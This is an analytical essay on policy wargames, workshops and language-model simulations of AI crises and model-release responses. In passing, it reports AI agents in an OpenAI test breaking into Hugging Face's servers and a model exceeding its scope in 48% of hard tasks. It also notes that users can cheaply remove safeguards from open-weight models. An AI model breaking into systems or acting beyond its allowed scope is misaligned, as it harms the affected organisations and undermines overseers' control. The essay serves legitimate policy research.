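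The other large experiment, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), used people with much more relevant experience. It had 580 players in 115 teams, and 56% of the players had worked for at least 15 years. The teams played in twelve sessions over about two years, at places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina.

Each team was the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had seized one of its regions. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded. The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether it learned that the neighbour had one that could disable its own. Some teams were given both conditions and some neither.

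The teams had no opponent, nobody adjudicated their moves, and the invasion came whatever they had done in the first scenario. The exercise is scripted in the sense used here, although Schneider and colleagues call it a wargame. They kept it this way so that they could compare results directly.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams that had the cyber weapon but were not vulnerable to one used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of teams that had it and were vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, even if it was vulnerable. This behavior did not match the widespread worry that a state will launch its nuclear weapons early if it might lose control of them, and Schneider and colleagues concluded that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear.

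If the four versions had about 29 teams each, chance would produce such a lopsided split between teams with and without the cyber weapon less than 1% of the time, so the experiment is good evidence that having the weapon mattered. It is weak evidence that being vulnerable as well made teams more careful about nuclear use. The difference between 21% and 11% would be about six teams against three, and chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

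Neither experiment shows how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. Players used them in 73% of the ordinary SIGNAL games, but only 9% of the teams in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario did. In SIGNAL, a nuclear weapon is a card played to win on points, and many players came from a university laboratory or Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. In Schneider and colleagues' game, the players were mostly experienced professionals who had to agree on a plan as a cabinet. More runs would make each estimate more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

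Schneider and colleagues' design would be the easiest for AI exercises to copy. RAND already has a short script and a similar cabinet format. RAND could give half the groups one extra fact, such as who launched the attack, and ask every group to fill in the same response form. Intelligence Rising would be harder to scale up because facilitators must rule on open-ended actions. Its designers could do without facilitators, as SIGNAL does, if they limited players to a fixed list of moves, but players could then no longer take actions that nobody had thought to list, such as nationalising a company.

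Recruiting members of the public may not solve the shortage of experts, because someone playing an AI regulator needs to know what a regulator can legally demand, and a short online tutorial is unlikely to teach this. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had a degree or relevant expertise, but their game used an abstract map.

### When one run is enough

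Some people who run games would say these calculations miss the point, because the organisers of an innovation game can learn about a new option even if it appears only once.

They are right if someone can check the option outside the game. For example, a team playing a developer might avoid the thirty-day rule by giving its model to a subsidiary on day 3 and calling this internal use. Lawyers could then read the rule and decide whether it allows this. It wouldn't matter that only one team had tried it, or even that its members were students. Only one Robot Insurgency group worried about communications, but its concern can also be checked, because engineers can examine whether the government's emergency networks depend on systems that such an attack would compromise.

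One run cannot show that companies would often use the loophole. It also cannot show that the loophole works if the only evidence is a facilitator's ruling that the regulator failed to notice. A government may not need to know either thing before rewriting the rule, because closing an obvious gap can be easy, but it would need better evidence before banning all internal use of new models.

In an alarming example from Schneider and colleagues, one team gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons and told them to do so in response to either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the country's nuclear command system. The team also planned to tell the enemy about these orders. The researchers already knew that vulnerable states might delegate launch authority, but this team turned the idea into a specific threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A military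 planner can examine the danger of that order without knowing how many other teams would give it.

The team described the order in its written plan. The response form also listed 16 possible actions, which made it easy to count what teams did, but the counts alone would have missed the details. An organiser who wants both counts and unexpected answers should leave space for an explanation.

Even people who only want new ideas have reason to repeat a game. If a useful idea occurs to one group in 20, four runs have a 19% chance of producing it and 43 runs have an 89% chance. For this purpose, the groups should be as different as possible, and the organisers can freely change the scenario. Comparing two rules requires similar groups and the same scenario, because any difference besides the rules could explain the result.

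### Thousands of scenarios by computer

Computers can explore far more combinations of conditions than people can play through. In exploratory modelling, analysts write a program that calculates a policy's results, then run it thousands of times with different values for the unknowns. They don't have to estimate how likely each value is. They look for policies that work acceptably under most conditions, and for the conditions under which a policy fails.

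For the thirty-day rule, analysts could vary the size of the regulator's staff, the length of the safety tests and how far behind the nearest rival is. After 10,000 runs, they might find that the rule fails mainly when the regulator has fewer than ten testers and a rival is less than a month behind. A government would then know to check both conditions before adopting the rule.

The program would still need an equation for whether the rival launches early. If the analysts assume it always does, all 10,000 runs will include that assumption, however widely the other numbers vary. The program is therefore most useful for choosing which few versions to run with human players. Researchers can also have language models play the roles, so that each run includes decisions again, provided the models decide roughly as people would.

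## Can AI systems play the missing runs?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can act as players at any hour and in any number. Organisers can have them play a minister, a company or a whole cabinet, or judge what a move leads to. Human experts are scarce and can play a script only once, so using models would remove the main limit on replays. But these replays would be of little use if the models chose differently from the people they stand in for.

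### How a model plays a role

The organisers first write a role prompt, which instructs the model to represent a particular actor and describes what that actor wants and knows. For the thirty-day rule, the actor might be a developer's chief executive who has just read the worrying test result. The model keeps no memory between requests, so a program adds the earlier events and moves to each new prompt. The prompt ends with an instruction to choose an action, often from a fixed list, and to give reasons. A person, a fixed rule or a second model then scores the answer, for example by recording whether the chief executive told the regulator.

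The model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different decision each time. Organisers can repeat a run hundreds of times, or change only the length of the wait. They don't need new players, because the model retains nothing from earlier runs, including the leak on day 20. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) needed 214 people to form 48 teams, but could simulate 80 games for every version of its instructions to a model. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), a computer search through hundreds of policy combinations cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days.

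A model can also fill a single seat in a game that people otherwise play. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 act as Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the crisis, which began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt gave each Russian institution a numerical weight, the largest for Putin's regime, and added 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force. It also included an escalation penalty that averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to produce one national decision with a short rationale.

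When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage of the boarding. Some attachés wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised this style of pressure just short of open conflict. But the experts found the play too measured. The model never made a nuclear threat, and its Russia had none of the real one's supply problems or garbled communication.

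Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the way language models tend to write. One game can't separate these causes, but a few cheap replays without the penalty could. The model's realism is harder to judge because no human team played Russia for comparison. The evidence is the experts' opinion of a single game.

### Do models choose as people do?

Lamparth and colleagues compared humans and models more directly. Their human teams advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Whatever a team recommended in the first move, it was told in the second that a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models received the same briefing and 21 possible actions. For each game, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players and then their decisions.

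GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and the newer GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were no better as stand-ins. These counts may be too high, because the researchers counted an action as matching if they found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The simulated discussions were worse than the decisions. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in which players hardly engaged with one another. Making every player a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the results. This is discouraging for simulating workshops.

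The experiment's results were mixed, although *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, summarises it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, but all three models also tended more towards holding fire unless fired upon. In the second move, the differences had no clear direction.

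All three models are now old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2. It was not a strict replication, because the human players were students and the scenarios were different. Three scenarios were international crises over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth was a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same reading material and options.

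In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second, the range fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models reproduced particular decisions little or no better than chance, which is a serious problem for a wargame because later turns matter most.

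However, this comparison uses little human data. The four scenarios had 22 actors, who would make 66 choices in a first round, and the researchers compared 63, so it seems that only one group played each actor. A second group of students might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. Agreement was highest for the wildfire and lowest for the Arctic, which could mean that models imitate people better in a shared emergency than in a contest, but this is only a reasonable guess because there was one wildfire game and one Arctic game.

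### Models as judges

A model can also act as umpire, which would help with games such as Intelligence Rising that need an experienced facilitator for every run. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistent such a judge would be, using 378 player actions from nine games. The games were about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players' actions came from a fixed script. Epstein kept the original dice rolls and had different judges rule on the same actions again, so any change in the results had to come from the judging.

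In the original games, a rulebook converted the player's estimate of an action's chance of success into a target for a 20-sided die. For example, a player claims a 60% chance, which gives a target of 9. The player has two more arguments for success than against, so the rulebook adds 2 to the roll. A roll of 10 becomes 12, and the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowed to set its own target, set it at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed on a 10.

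Epstein used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5, and ran each at least twice. When the models could only adjust the rulebook's ruling (semi-rigid adjudication), a repeat by the same model changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When the models set the target themselves (free adjudication), a repeat changed 14% to 16%. Switching models changed about three percentage points more of the outcomes than a repeat did, but nine games are too few to be sure of that gap. The judge's freedom therefore seems to affect consistency more than the choice between these two models.

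These changes are easy to miss because they largely cancel out. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only eight. Some of the exercise's conclusions, however, depended on very few rulings. The conclusion that the next generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work rested on 15. It held in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed whenever Epstein ran a judge again. A conclusion that rested on 190 rulings held in all nine games on every judge's first run, and in eight on one repeat run. Organisers of any game, including games with human facilitators, could usefully publish such counts.

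Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that built the exercise, and declares that the consultancy could profit from wider use of these adjudication methods. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein used Claude, the model family that includes Opus 5, to write the analysis scripts and draft the text. The logs are available on request, but the game software is not. These are good reasons to want an independent replication, though the main finding, that a judge with more freedom is less consistent, is not surprising.

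A bigger limitation is that no human umpire ruled on the same actions, so the experiment measures consistency, not accuracy. Consistent rulings can still be inaccurate. The rulebook, for example, gives the same ruling every time, but it gave actions an average 74% chance of success when the players had claimed only 59%.

### A thousand runs of one model

The main objection to simulated players is based on the same difference between consistency and accuracy. A thousand runs of one model repeat one set of assumptions about how people behave. They give a precise estimate of what the model does, which may be a poor estimate of what people would do.

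Extra runs with a language model can make a researcher more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose 30% of real developer teams would release their model before the thirty days were up, but a language model playing the developer does so in only 15% of runs. After 20 runs with three early releases, the 95% interval is 3% to 38%, which includes the true figure. After 1,000 runs with 150 early releases, the interval narrows to 13% to 17% and no longer includes it.

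If *m* is the model's rate, *t* the true rate and *n* the number of runs, the typical error of the estimate is:

√[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (*m* − *t*)²]

More runs shrink only the first term. The second stays at the square of 15 percentage points, so the typical error never falls below 15 points. An estimate from ten representative human groups would have a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 14.5 points. In this example, ten human runs are slightly better than any number of simulated ones. If the model were off by only two points, a large number of simulated runs would be far more accurate than the ten human ones, but nobody can know how far off the model is without some human runs to compare it with.

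*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) provides a real example of a precise result about a model. It examines why organisations that know the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), often fail to make real use of it. GPT-5.5 played four roles at a lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system. The lender used either a model that scores loan applicants or a chatbot-like assistant for the staff who assess them. Each role faced three hard cases: a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had drifted into relying too much on the system. GPT-5.5 gave five responses to each of the 24 combinations of role, system and case, and a language model scored all 120 responses in a separate step.

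Every response earned full marks for understanding of the role and clear responsibilities. The scorer judged that all 30 of the top executive's responses would improve the organisation's ability to notice, decide and correct, compared with 18 of the line executive's, six of the middle manager's and three of the system owner's. Scores for reducing risk depended more on the kind of AI. The scorer judged a reduction plausible in 17 of 60 responses about the scoring model but only five of 60 about the assistant, whose risks depend on how staff use it.

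If role made no difference, a gap this large between the roles would occur by chance less than once in a million times. But that figure applies to GPT-5.5's answers and the scorer's marks, not to the staff of real lenders. The scoring also favoured executives, because it gave credit when a warning reached someone with the authority to act, and executives already have that authority. Simons and Broniatowski say they weren't trying to predict real behaviour, and that their simulated staff knew their organisation unusually well. They propose testing human teams next. Their practical suggestion, that NIST should say who needs the authority to act on each finding, is sensible and easy to discuss with bank staff, and another thousand responses from GPT-5.5 would add almost nothing to the case for it.

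### Several models

One reply is to use models from different developers, so that a single model's habits don't decide the result. *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier study in which Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. *AI Arms and Influence* found similar tendencies in newer versions. A researcher who used only one of these model families to simulate the race between two developers could mistake that family's tendencies for the way companies behave.

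Running several model families would reveal that problem, but not an error they all share. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The six models scored 0.41 among themselves, and the score fell slightly to 0.39 when the students were included. Agreement among the six models therefore doesn't provide six independent pieces of evidence about what people would do.

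Disagreement within a panel may not be a useful warning either. Epstein expected the four judges to differ most on the rulings that were easiest to overturn, but found almost no correlation (0.02). The judges could also answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

### Calibration against people

Researchers can also adjust a model until it matches human data, then test it on data not used in the adjustment. Lamparth and colleagues took a small step toward this by giving their simulated players the backgrounds of real participants, but this made no significant difference.

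Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, went much further, though with public records instead of human games. They collected 1,233 AI laws, rules and other policies, along with evidence such as lobbying disclosures and company filings. In 679 cases, human annotators recorded whom a policy affected and whether it helped or harmed them. Models then had to predict those effects for policies from 2024 onwards. The primary model's training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have read about the results. Newer models might have, and a model could also have read a published script such as Robot Insurgency before playing it.

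Predictions of whether each actor was helped or harmed were worse when every actor had its own model, as in a role-play, than when a single model considered all the actors together. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, the single model scored 0.77 and the separate models scored 0.65. Three rounds of messages between the actors raised the separate models' score only to 0.70.

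Calibration helped a smaller model, whose score rose from 0.60 to 0.72 after Le and colleagues trained it further on past cases. It was tested on a different set of cases, so its score can't be compared with the 0.77. In predicting whether a proposal would become law, a model that read the text scored 0.80 on average across adopted and failed proposals, while predicting from the jurisdiction alone scored 0.86. Adding the events that led up to the proposal raised the model's score to 0.89.

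The coalitions that the simulated actors formed also depended heavily on the instructions. None of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors until the researchers told the models to reach across that divide. With that instruction, 37 of 72 did. Le and colleagues rightly treat this as an effect of the instruction. An organiser could get results suggesting that the two countries would cooperate on AI safety by adding one sentence to the instructions.

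None of these studies adjusted a model on some human runs of an AI policy exercise and then used it to predict the others. RAND could try this with its ten runs of Viral Uplift by tuning the prompts on five groups and recording predictions for the other five before looking at their notes. Five groups would be enough to show that a model was badly wrong, but too few to confirm that it was good.

### Finding options only

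The most modest use of simulation is to look for ideas for people to examine. Barnett and colleagues designed their method for this. They studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each, such as labels on AI-written news. The 31 suggestions about political manipulation alone allow more than two billion combinations, so the researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far and makes small random changes.

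For each combination, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. The search took into account the improvement, the measures' popularity with the public and their cost, which the researchers estimated themselves. As a check, 109 people rated 18 stories, and o3-mini's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, where 1 would be a perfect match.

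The search usually recommended a single measure when harm, cost and popularity had equal weight, and an average of 11 when only harm counted. Human judgement was still needed, because two thirds of the runs that left out cost included at least one measure that the researchers had judged legally or technically unworkable.

Barnett and colleagues stress that the ratings reflect perceived harm. The method also assumes that the measures reduce the harm to some degree in the rewritten story, so it is a poor way to discover that publishers would ignore a labelling rule. It can still produce a varied shortlist, and about two thirds of the combinations it suggested were unique. But no policymakers have tried it yet, so it isn't clear whether the shortlist is better than one they could write in an afternoon.

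A model's ideas need as much checking as a person's, and perhaps a little more. In the Arctic game, the simulated Russia declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around its platform, citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones.

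## How well does each method capture responses to a model release?

When a developer releases a frontier model, at least four parties have decisions to make. The developer decides when to release it, who gets access and which safeguards to build in. Rivals match the release or hold back. Regulators test or restrict the model, question the developer, or wait. Deployers adopt the model, delay, patch their systems or switch to another supplier.

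Each decision about a model release changes the options for the next. Suppose a developer has a model that can help an unskilled person break into computer networks, and publishes its weights, the trained parameters that anyone needs to run it. A regulator who later judges the model too dangerous can't have it withdrawn, because copies are already on thousands of machines. If the developer had instead offered the model to 50 vetted companies through its own servers, the regulator could have had it switched off within a day.

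The regulator also has to consider rivals and deployers. If a rival already sells a similar model, the 50 companies can switch to it, and the danger moves to another supplier. If a hospital uses the model to schedule operations, shutting it off could harm patients, so the regulator may wait until the hospital has a replacement.

If the developer has three options (release to everyone, release in stages, or wait), a rival has two, and the regulator and deployers have four each, there are 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 96 combinations. Some can't happen, since nobody can adopt a model that the developer has held back, but a script without branches covers only one of those that can.

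An exercise captures a response to a model release if a participant can choose it and the others then have to deal with that choice. If the organisers script the response beforehand, they may have guessed correctly, but the exercise is no evidence that they did. A discussion can partly capture responses, because participants say what they would do, but nobody has to deal with the consequences.

### FlowGPT

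The exercises that come closest to a release crisis took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They based the scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In each of the three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND published the findings in July 2026.

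In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Ministers who act against the company must therefore admit that their own oversight failed, and they damage an asset they have called strategic. This is a good complication because a government with money and reputation at stake may be slower to restrict a model than one that only regulates it.

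In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appears that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints. Ministers could press FlowGPT's developer to block users or strengthen its filters, but this leverage is useless against a model that people run on their own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains why safeguards on such models are weak. Users can cheaply remove them by training the model further, and well-meaning users can damage them by accident. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Meta prohibited military use in its licence, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

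An equally capable open-weight competitor is plausible. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open-weight models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. They also expected the gap to narrow. It is less clear that such a competitor would arrive during the same crisis.

RAND says six issues dominated the discussions, but its summary lists seven. The summary also lists six priorities for preparing for a crisis. RAND lists the issues and priorities separately, and the table matches them by subject.

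| Issue that officials discussed | Priority on the same subject |
|---|---|
| When AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis rather than a routine problem | Escalation thresholds agreed in advance |
| How to deal with a developer the state has backed | Structured information flows from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage |
| How to manage risks when nobody can reliably evaluate the model's capabilities | Independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks |
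| How to prevent misuse of open-weight models | None specifically |
| How to protect critical infrastructure | Systematic reviews of cyberdefences |
| How to use the crisis to improve institutions | None specifically |
| Whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries | International frameworks that can start working quickly |
| None specifically | Specific, practical warnings for those most exposed |

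None of the priorities would stop a company from publishing a dangerous model or restore safeguards that users have removed. Cyberdefence reviews and international frameworks could limit the damage, and that may be the most a cabinet can do after an open-weight release. But the priorities are more useful for the first turn than for the second.

The findings about government are the most convincing. Without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Senior officials are likely to know about such gaps, or know whom to ask, and their governments can check whether the assessments exist.

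The findings about FlowGPT's developer are weaker because it may have had no player. RAND's summary describes only participants who sat in the cabinet. The government relied on the company for voluntary risk assessments and any other information it chose to share. If nobody played the company, the organisers decided how much it shared. A real company that depended on public money might have given officials full access on the first day, or its lawyers might have refused every request.

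The call for independent evaluators also suits one of the organisers, the UK institute, whose job is to evaluate models. The call could still be right, because somebody has to check a developer's account of its own model, and the three governments could reasonably want their own staff to do it.

The rival almost certainly appeared whatever the ministers did. RAND reports the same second turn for all three sessions and mentions no alternative. In the Day After format it used, a later stage of the crisis normally follows regardless of what participants recommend. A fixed launch is realistic in one respect, because the Dutch cabinet has little power over a foreign company that wants to release a model.

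But a rival whose actions are fixed in advance can't react to the ministers. If they had shut FlowGPT down, its customers would have needed a replacement, and the rival would have had more reason to launch. If they had left FlowGPT running, the rival might have preferred to keep its own model closed and sell access. The exercise could capture how officials respond to an open-weight release, but not how their earlier decisions make one more or less likely.

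### Who has a seat

Exercises for governments often have no one playing the developer. In RAND's American series, the scenarios that Smith and colleagues, Predd and colleagues, and Shenk and colleagues describe all put participants on a US cabinet committee. Two Moonshots does this even though it begins with an American company's claim to have built AGI, which makes the company's next decision important.

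Other organisers have included developers. In May 2026, RAND held an exercise at a retreat in California with leaders from several advanced AI laboratories, officials from six federal agencies and senior congressional staff. According to its host, Sunnylands (2026), participants responded in real time to a simulated "cyber surprise" and shared a concern about how quickly AI capabilities were advancing. Someone who runs a laboratory can correct an official's idea of what it would do. But Sunnylands doesn't say whether these leaders played their own companies, or whether their decisions changed anything.

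CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that the US cybersecurity agency held with industry, federal and international participants. The exercises dealt with security incidents and were meant to improve information sharing, so they covered only part of what follows a release. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) reports on three days of facilitated conversation, scenario exercises and tabletop simulations. The guest list was unusually broad and included business leaders, labour advocates and faith communities.

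The table distinguishes people who attend from teams that can make moves. "Industry" marks cases where the organisers don't say how many companies build AI and how many only use it.

| Exercise | Developers | Governments and regulators | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT | No player named | Officials discuss as ministers | No player named |
| Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift | No player | Participants discuss as a US cabinet committee | No player |
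| Intelligence Rising | Two company teams make moves | Two government teams make moves | No separate team |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | Company leaders and safety team make moves | US and Chinese governments make moves | No separate role |
| French cybersecurity agency's Paris exercise | Specialists discuss a fictional supplier | Agency organises the exercise | Specialists discuss two fictional customers |
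| CISA's two exercises | Industry attends | Federal and international participants attend | Industry attends |
| RAND's exercise at Sunnylands | Laboratory leaders attend | Officials from six agencies attend | None mentioned |
| Ottawa workshop | Industry attends | Security officials attend | Industry attends |
| Ashby Workshops | Technologists attend | Policymakers attend | Business leaders attend |

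None of these exercises gives deployers a team that can make moves. Developers have one only in Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, where the facilitator has to judge many of the results. Workshops can cover more kinds of organisation because organisers only need to invite another guest, while each extra team in a wargame needs goals, resources and rules.

Inviting the relevant people to a workshop does not ensure that it captures how they would respond to a model release. Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew participants from government, academia and business, but their five scenarios concerned broad AI futures. An industry representative who spends the day discussing superintelligence may never get to explain how her company decides whether to install a new model.

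### Developers: wait, release or something in between

Intelligence Rising has the best record of developers' decisions because separate teams play the companies. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered the choice in almost every game.

The players in charge of companies knew safety was important and spent a good deal of time telling both governments so. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety. But as the most advanced technology came within reach, companies usually ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it, because they didn't want to bear the cost alone while a competitor spent everything on research.

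No team held back an advanced system that it could already deploy, but players were sometimes willing to slow down before that point. In some games, they paused development before anyone had reached the most advanced level, and this often prevented a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such pauses may be less realistic.

The game's rules give a team good reason not to wait, because waiting doesn't protect it from a rival's unsafe system. When several teams reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, each rolls separately to find out whether its system is safe, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone.

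Suppose a team is deciding whether to deploy a system when a rival is about to deploy its own, and each system has a probability *s* of being safe. The team values a shared victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and survival in a world where only the rival has the technology at *v*. If the team deploys, both systems must be safe, so its expected result is *s*². If it waits, only the rival's system must be safe, so its expected result is *sv*. Waiting is better only if *v* is greater than *s*.

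With a 70% chance of safety, for example, the team should wait only if it considers second place more than 70% as good as sharing first. Waiting would raise the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 49% to 70%. But a team trying to meet its victory condition will probably rate second place well below 70% as good, especially on the final turn, when it can't catch up later.

A real company that delays a model in September can usually release it in November. It also has options besides releasing or waiting, such as a phased release, which OpenAI chose for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of the release on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it over the following days.

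OpenAI also adjusted the safeguards, building Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. One example is writing working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт. The article adds that OpenAI planned to gradually give vetted security specialists less restricted access so they could confirm flaws and analyse malicious software.

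Safety concerns also affected the timing. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company slowed some of its frontier development and paused one kind of training for two weeks. Стандарт reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen security, isolation and monitoring, and that the company said it was prepared to slow down again if it couldn't ensure enough control.

The incident also led OpenAI to build a test of whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards. OpenAI designed the test itself, so a regulator would have good reason to repeat it independently.

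OpenAI's slowdown is more like the pauses in development that some players of Intelligence Rising chose than a decision to hold back a finished system. The comparison with the game is imperfect, mainly because the technology differs. The most advanced AI in the game transforms society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did, and a company may expect that deploying it first will decide the future. According to Ruberry, OpenAI described Astra as meaningfully approximating AGI. Even if that is right, OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models to the public less than two months before Astra, so it could slow down in August and still have a recent product to sell.

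The game's rules also build in a race. OpenAI had commercial rivals in the summer of 2026, but it had also had a recent, embarrassing security incident, which may have made rushing seem riskier than a short delay. No team in the game would face quite the same pressure unless the players or facilitator created it.

OpenAI's conduct shows that safety concerns can slow a developer down even when it has rivals, but it doesn't refute the game's finding, which may still describe what companies would do with a far more powerful system. OpenAI gave Astra to a few organisations first and to the paying public within days, while keeping some of its cyber capabilities restricted. A report that records only whether a team delayed would miss these choices. Players of Intelligence Rising can invent a staged release because the game's policy actions are open-ended, but the facilitator has to decide how much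 danger it prevents.

A scripted exercise with no developer can't capture any of these choices. A workshop can capture more of the reasoning, because a developer's safety lead might explain which test result would stop a release and who has the authority to overrule her. But she might also describe the process her company would like to have rather than the one it has. Players in Intelligence Rising praised safety in negotiations and then cut corners, which is a good reason to treat a developer's statements in a workshop with some caution.

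### Rivals: match, hold back or attack

Intelligence Rising is also the best of these exercises at capturing rivals' responses, since another team decides what the competitor does. When teams made all their research public, a race between the companies almost always followed. The companies recruited each other's researchers and chose projects that would let them do more research.

In quite a few games, a government and company that had fallen behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Neither FlowGPT's fixed competitor nor the scripted rival that launches on day 10 could do anything so unexpected. A real government might not attack, but an exercise should at least let a rival do something other than launch its own model.

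The game captures the actions of open-weight rivals poorly because no team plays them. FlowGPT includes an open-weight rival, but nobody decides what it does. Neither exercise tests whether a company that is behind will publish its weights to win users from the leader, a decision that matters a great deal to regulators.

Competing developers' models are close enough in capability for this to be a practical concern. Özcan and colleagues describe how, in early 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, one closed and the other open-weight. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had released better closed models, and DeepSeek had released an update that nearly matched them. Each company also had its own standards, so one developer can release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

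In a workshop, a participant from a smaller developer could say what would make her company publish. But she would be describing a possible move against other companies in the room, so she might well withhold the most useful part. A private written answer would help, as long as the organisers could keep it confidential.

### Regulators: test, question, restrict or wait

Exercises for officials are best at capturing how regulators and ministers respond. The FlowGPT sessions showed how officials try to define a crisis, whom they want to warn and what they wish they had prepared. But the cabinet's decisions had no reported effect on the company or its customers, and a real case from 2026 shows how much of the response this can leave out.

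In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a US export-control directive then in force against Anthropic. It required the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In effect, the directive disabled the models for every customer.

On paper, the government's restriction applied only to foreigners, but American deployers also suddenly lost service. This is probably because a company that can't reliably establish every user's nationality has to block everybody.

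In RAND's cabinet format, participants could recommend the directive, but the next turn would go ahead as planned even if American businesses had just lost their model. In Intelligence Rising, the US team could impose the directive as one of its two policy actions. No team represents customers, so the game would include the effect on them only if the facilitator thought of it.

A workshop would be most likely to discover the problem if it included someone who manages customer accounts at an AI company. She could point out that the company doesn't know its users' nationalities, and the officials could change the directive during the session. If only ministers and security experts attended, a workshop could miss the problem as easily as a scripted wargame.

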